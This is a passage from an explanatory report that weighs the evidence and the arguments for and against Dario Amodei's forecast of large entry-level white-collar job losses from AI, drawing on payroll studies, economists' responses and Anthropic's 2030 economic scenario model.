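Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two-fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Total employment at these companies grew by about 6 percent, and the economists found no sign of widespread displacement.

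The study's headline figure was 13 percent in August 2025 and 16 percent in the version Brynjolfsson and colleagues released that November. These figures aren't comparable with the 19 percent, because they came from a statistical model that adjusted for how each company was doing. That model became more sensitive to technical choices after the economists improved their data. On the simpler measure, the shortfall grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. At that pace it would reach about 36 percent by May 2030. Amodei expects AI's effects to accelerate, so assuming a constant pace may be unfair to him. But part of the gap comes from growth in other jobs rather than losses in exposed ones.

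The pattern matches the sequence in the original Axios column, in which employers stop hiring before they lay anyone off. Companies were hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs, but young workers already in those jobs were not leaving or losing them more often than before. The declines were largest where Index data show people using Claude for automation, while jobs with mostly collaborative use had no similar decline.

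Interest rates are a rival explanation, since the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Remote work is another, because it may make junior staff harder to train. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested both explanations by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations again, this time allowing for other differences between occupations. The table shows the gap in employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 at companies with records back to 2018.

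| Difference between occupations allowed for | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Working from home | 15.2 points |
| Share of college graduates | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap on this test. But the measure of sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected industries that produce goods, so it may understate how the 2022 increases affected offices. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall, which is better evidence against that explanation.

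Education is a much bigger problem for the AI explanation. Controlling for it halves the gap, and with all three controls the estimate is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. How much this matters depends on why graduates' jobs are doing badly. The control wrongly removes part of AI's effect if AI is good at exactly the textbook knowledge that colleges teach, but it is appropriate if the pandemic left recent graduates less prepared. The payroll records can't distinguish between these explanations, and the economists describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

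The ADP companies may also be unrepresentative. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13.2 points in the payroll data but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Most of the difference between the two sources comes from education, health care and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, which include many of the junior jobs Amodei named, the gaps were similar, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. The finding is therefore more credible for the office jobs in his forecast than for the economy as a whole.

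### Graduates in the summer of 2026

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant effect. They used the same household survey as Massenkoff and McCrory to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer in education. Graduates' unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than during the rest of the year, so they compared June to August 2026 with the previous four summers.

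Fairlie and Wu also compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. A slump in office work should also hurt older graduates, and a general freeze on hiring beginners should also hurt young people without degrees. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly relative to either group. The result was the same when Fairlie and Wu included people who wanted a job but were not actively searching, whose omission is one of the main weaknesses of the official rate. They found some evidence of higher unemployment in occupations that allow remote work, so remote work remains a plausible explanation.

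This result is compatible with the payroll study. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted young people in particular occupations, whereas Fairlie and Wu counted graduates without work. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop lowers the count of young programmers, but she is not unemployed. In the latest figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, recent graduates' unemployment had fallen to 5.2 percent, but 42.5 percent of them worked in jobs that don't usually require a degree, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026). Many graduates took such jobs long before ChatGPT, so AI can't account for all of the 42.5 percent. But for now, AI seems more likely to leave graduates with a worse first job than with no job.

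### McCrory's forecast

In a July 2026 essay on X that brought together the company's research, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, reported that newer government data still showed no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose tasks Claude often automates. Lichtenberg reported that hiring of young people in exposed jobs had slowed over the past year. According to Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026), McCrory thought it difficult to separate AI's effect on hiring from the effects of the post-pandemic slowdown, tighter monetary policy and remote work.

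He argued that AI is still too uneven to replace people outright. There is no O*NET occupation in which Claude handles every task, but a law firm can hire fewer juniors long before a model can do everything a lawyer does. People who know a field well also get better results from Claude and recover more often when it makes a mistake. This mainly helps experienced workers. New graduates have the least expertise to contribute, which may be why the payroll data show losses only among the young.

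McCrory wrote that he doesn't expect unemployment "to be noticeably higher a year from now", or at least not because of AI. He allowed that this could change if AI automates research. His forecast runs only to July 2027, so it doesn't contradict Amodei's, which runs to May 2030. If McCrory is right and unemployment is still about 4 percent in July 2027, it would have to rise six points in the next 34 months to reach the bottom of Amodei's range. In the recession that began in 2007, it rose five points in about two years.

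## How officials, other chief executives and economists answered

By the end of June 2025, the head of Nvidia, two leaders of OpenAI and the White House's chief adviser on AI had rejected Amodei's forecast. Some argued that AI would create more work than it destroyed, others that it would spread too slowly to do much damage, and a few questioned his motives.

### Cheaper work and the demand for workers

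Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use. He told reporters in Paris that June that some jobs would become obsolete, but that "whenever companies are more productive, they hire more people" (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*). A month later he allowed one exception, saying AI would cause massive job losses if "the world runs out of ideas" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Jensen Huang says AI isn’t likely to cause mass layoffs*).

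At a live recording of the podcast Hard Fork, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that companies that had expected to need fewer programmers were finding that they needed more, because demand for code far exceeds what people can write. In his example, which Metacast transcribed, a company makes 100 times as much product with 10 times as many people, and has 30 times the revenue even though prices fall.

This is the Jevons paradox, which Amodei invoked in May 2026. Whether it protects jobs depends mainly on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. If workers become ten times as productive and the price falls to a tenth, an elasticity of *e* multiplies sales by 10^*e* and the number of workers needed by 10^(*e* − 1). At an elasticity of 1, sales grow tenfold and the number of jobs stays the same. At 0.5, sales roughly triple and about two-thirds of the jobs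 disappear. At 1.5, employment roughly triples.

Altman's example works only with a much higher elasticity. His company sells 100 times as much for 30 times the revenue, so its price has fallen only to 30 percent of the original, although each worker produces ten times as much. For that price cut to increase sales a hundredfold, the elasticity would have to be about 3.8. If it were 1, the company would need a third of its original staff. When companies keep most of the savings as profit, customers have little reason to buy more.

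The historical evidence on whether automation reduces employment is mixed. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, cites a study of Finnish firms that adopted industrial automation between 1994 and 2018. Their employment grew by 23 percent because they used the machines to make new products. In farming, however, productivity grew much faster than demand for food, and employment collapsed. The economist David Autor thinks demand for health care, education and code is almost limitless. Tawil doubts that companies would sue twice as often if lawyers cost half as much, and if he is right, paralegals could lose jobs.

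Openings for software engineers on the job site Indeed rose by more than 18 percent in a year while total openings fell by 4.3 percent, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). The figures support Altman, but they don't show how many of the engineering openings were for beginners.

Amodei's main reply is about speed. If productivity grows tenfold, demand has to grow by about 6 percent a year to keep everyone employed if the change takes 40 years, and by 58 percent a year if it takes five. At the same podcast recording, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, offered farming as a reassuring precedent, since it employed 40 percent of people in 1900 and employs 2 percent today. But that share shrank by an average of only 2.4 percent a year, while losing half of entry-level white-collar jobs in five years means losing 13 percent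 a year.

Amodei also expects AI to do much of the new work. A law firm that sells ten times as much advice needs more lawyers only if people still have to produce that advice. Tawil quotes him as willing to "bet pretty strongly against" new jobs fully replacing the lost ones.

### Whose interest the warning serves

Huang also said in Paris that Amodei expects AI to put everyone out of work and uses that prediction to argue that Anthropic should be "the only company building it". An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that Amodei had never claimed that only Anthropic could build safe AI, and that he wanted a national transparency standard that would bind Anthropic too.

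A simpler version of the charge is that the warning is an advertisement, since an employer who hears that AI can replace half of its junior staff may well want to buy it. Romero (2025), in *The AI Job Apocalypse Is Always Nigh*, objected that the predictions come from the people selling the product. He answered Amodei's warning with "Then stop", and argued that a company that expects to do damage has a duty to avoid it or compensate for it. A token tax would be a form of compensation, but Amodei opposes a pause by the United States alone.

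In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025). Regulatory capture means shaping regulation to suit the companies it is supposed to control. Amodei published a long rebuttal of what he called "inaccurate claims". Reid Hoffman, a partner in a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, defended the company as "one of the good guys" (Fortune, 2025).

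Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving the post, on a podcast he co-hosts. Amodei replied on X that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" and help smaller ones. He pointed out that many of the rules it had supported exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. Such exemptions protect a start-up until it grows large enough to threaten Anthropic, so they address only part of the charge.

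Sacks was complaining about safety rules, and his charge fits Amodei's economic proposals much less well. Kahn reported that Anthropic's revenue was then running at $65 billion a year. At that level, a 3 percent token tax would cost the company almost $2 billion a year unless it could pass the tax on to customers. A flat rate would also give it no obvious advantage over smaller sellers.

The company was also preparing for a possible stock market listing that August. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, more than 20 times its annual revenue. At that price, they were expecting businesses to hand over much more work to AI, so a forecast of mass automation could help to justify the valuation. But the investor Gavin Baker, a guest on the August podcast, thought Amodei's warnings were bad for business. He blamed them for turning the public against AI, which has increased opposition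 to new data centers. Amodei answered that the public distrusts AI companies mainly because they have not yet delivered on their promises, and called that failing "totally on us".

Amodei's critics have interests too. Nvidia sells more chips if more companies build AI, OpenAI competes with Anthropic for customers, and Sacks is a longtime technology investor. Their motives are a reason to check what each of them claims, but don't show whether half of entry-level jobs will disappear.

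In his first interview with Axios, Amodei anticipated the accusation of hype and said skeptics should ask themselves, "Well, what if they're right?" That question is a good argument for cheap precautions, such as collecting better data on hiring, but a weaker one for expensive precautions. It is no reason to believe his numbers, since anyone predicting a disaster could ask the same question.

Amodei thinks workers are "already a little bit better off" for having been warned. That assumes a false alarm does little harm, but a student who gives up on law because of a wrong forecast is harmed by it. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, also disagreed in May 2026. He worried about young people who take such predictions seriously, and urged high school students to go to college and study what they enjoy, according to Fortune (2026).

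### Slow employers and incomplete machines

Sacks also made an economic argument. "I think it's actually very hard to replace a human job entirely," he told a conference in Washington in June 2025, adding that AI could more easily replace pieces of one. CNN's Struyk reported that Sacks did not expect 20 percent unemployment. According to HCAMag's *White House AI czar downplays AI’s impact on employment*, he expected AI to make workers more productive, as he said every earlier technology revolution had done. That August he again called fears of job losses overhyped, Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*.

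However, a machine can eliminate jobs without doing every part of them. Tawil gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four self-checkout machines and one employee to watch them. The shop employs three fewer people, even though the machines can't do everything a cashier does.

Lightcap said OpenAI had "no evidence" that companies were replacing entry-level workers wholesale. Altman said society has too much inertia to lose half its jobs in a few years, even if the technology were ready, although he expected faster change than in the past. Platformer's *Sam Altman upstages the critics* summarized their argument as a claim that technology spreads more slowly than Amodei suggests. Altman thought entry-level workers would do best because they are the most fluent with AI, and Lightcap said employers worried more about people who had done the same routine job for 30 years. So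 far, however, payroll data show the losses among the youngest workers.

Tawil divides the debate into three camps. The "alarmed", including Amodei and the economist Anton Korinek, expect AI to replace a large portion of white-collar labor over roughly a decade. The "patient", such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect the change to take several decades. The "excited", such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, expect AI to create more jobs than it eliminates. A decade is longer than Amodei's own timeline of one to five years, so an economist could share most of his worry and still reject his timeline.

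Those who expect slower change doubt that AI can do enough of the work. In March 2026 the best system on the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance projects that take people several days, matched human quality on about 4 percent of them. But on GDPval, an OpenAI test of office tasks that take about seven hours, expert judges rated the work of that month's new GPT model at least as good as professionals' work 83 percent of the time. Longer projects give a model more chances to make mistakes, which may explain some of the difference. Models have improved since then, so this objection will probably weaken sooner than the others.

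Reliability may be a more lasting problem. If a model gets 99 legal briefs right and invents a case in the hundredth, a lawyer may have to check all 100. Checking reduces the time saved but needn't eliminate it, since a firm still saves seven hours on a brief that takes ten to write and three to check. It would also do little to help junior lawyers, because the model would do the drafting they used to do and an experienced lawyer would probably do the checking.

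Employers also have to reorganize to make full use of AI. Factories took more than 40 years to do so with electricity, and many companies today keep their data in dozens of incompatible systems. Laws on professional licensing and liability limit what AI may do. Cost can slow adoption too. In 2026, Uber's chief operating officer said AI spending was getting "harder to justify", Axios reported.

Executives' claims are a poor guide to how widely companies have adopted AI. In June 2025 Marc Benioff said AI was doing 30 to 50 percent of the work at his company, Salesforce, but Platformer wrote that this "seems obviously false". Layoffs are not much better evidence of adoption. Sophia Velastegui, formerly Microsoft's chief AI officer, told Axios that AI was becoming a convenient explanation for any layoff, and that companies also cut jobs to pay for AI.

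The best reply to those who expect slow adoption is that new companies don't have to reorganize. A law firm that builds its work around AI from the start can undercut older firms and take their clients, whatever state the older firms' computer systems are in. It is also much easier for a company to stop hiring than to redesign itself, so slow adoption is a stronger argument against 20 percent unemployment by 2030 than against a bad job market for graduates.

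### A boom with mass unemployment

Amodei's scenario of 10 percent growth with 20 percent of people out of work looks contradictory, because people who lose their wages buy less, and companies that can't sell their products stop expanding. In September 2026 Anthropic published an economic model that partly tests whether high growth and high unemployment can coexist.

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) treat every job as a bundle of tasks. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* illustrates this with a nurse. AI can't bathe her patients, but it can help her draft discharge instructions and may record vital signs by itself. It may also give her new tasks, such as checking how well an AI system triages patients.

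The model applies this to the whole US economy up to 2030. It puts managers, professionals, and sales and office staff in a "cognitive" group, which makes up 62 percent of workers, and assumes that AI doesn't directly affect anyone else's work. When AI takes over cognitive tasks, some workers in that group lose their jobs and are unemployed while they look for new ones, mostly outside the group. The table shows the results for 2030.

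| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks done with AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Capital's share of income | 40.0% | 40.6% | 43.9% | 54.8% |

Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to these scenarios or call any of them the most likely. They surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI's future abilities and use, and the typical answers produced results close to those of the substantial scenario.

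The extreme case combines several strong assumptions. AI becomes able to do half of all tasks in the economy, and people use it for 60 percent of those, which gives the 30 percent in the table. AI more than doubles productivity on those tasks and does 90 percent of them without a human. It creates no new tasks for people, and displaced office workers find it about four times as hard as usual to move into other occupations. Anthropic thinks this would probably require both self-improving AI and rapid adoption.

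Under those assumptions, very fast growth and high unemployment would occur together because machines would produce the extra output. Nearly 14 percent of workers would lose their jobs to AI, and fewer than half of them would find new ones, according to Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026).

But the model's results don't match Amodei's numbers. Growth of 10 percent lies between the substantial and extreme cases, which have unemployment of 4.6 and 11.9 percent. Even the extreme case is near the bottom of his range of 10 to 20 percent. Korinek and colleagues also tried different assumptions about pay. If cognitive workers' wages adjust very slowly, unemployment in the extreme case reaches 15.2 percent. If wages fall freely, it is only 3.1 percent, but cognitive workers earn 42 percent less than they would have without AI.

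The model also doesn't address the objection about missing customers, because it calculates GDP from what the economy can produce, regardless of whether anyone can afford to buy it, as Fortune pointed out in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). In the extreme case, labor's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent while GDP ends up 32 percent higher than without AI. Total wages therefore hardly change (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60), and almost all the extra income goes to the owners of capital. If those owners don't spend or invest it, growth would be lower and unemployment higher.

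The gains from a smaller boom could be harder to share. Korinek and colleagues describe a case in which AI replaces many workers but makes the work only moderately more productive, and the economy is slow to add capital. In that case, GDP is 7 percent higher than without AI, but total wages fall, and protecting cognitive workers' incomes would take 84 percent of the gain.

The model also leaves out recessions, financial crises and robots that could take the physical jobs displaced office workers move into. Including them would probably raise unemployment. The model omits government policy too, which might lower it. Some of the economists who reviewed a draft doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all, and some thought the extreme case was better read as a thought experiment. Every worker in a group earns the same wage, so the model has no junior employees and can't test Amodei's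 forecast about entry-level jobs.

Today's low unemployment doesn't rule out any of the three scenarios, because they barely differ before 2028. Korinek said in *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) that the next year or two would show how quickly AI was improving and spreading.

### Who agreed and who changed position

Steve Bannon, an adviser in Trump's first term, agreed with Amodei from the start. He told Axios in May 2025 that administrative, managerial and technology jobs for people under 30 "are going to be eviscerated", and that this would be a major issue in the 2028 presidential race. Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, called mass unemployment from AI "a potential crisis on the horizon". Senator Bernie Sanders's office warned that AI could replace nearly 100 million jobs in ten years, according to Tawil. That is about 60 percent of U.S. jobs, far more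 than Amodei predicted.

None of these three runs an AI company, so the worry is hard to dismiss as a sales pitch. But their support doesn't make Amodei's percentages more accurate.

Huang was still rejecting the warnings in the spring of 2026, and he blamed them partly on chief executives who assume they know everything (Ma, 2026).

Altman has moved further from Amodei's view. In June 2025 he rejected Amodei's timetable but thought whole categories of jobs might disappear. In May 2026 he said he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and was "delighted to be wrong about this". The same week, Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah told a Vatican conference that there was "a real possibility that AI will displace human labor at very large scale", Axios reported. Both statements can be true, because Altman was describing the first year of a forecast that runs until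 2030.
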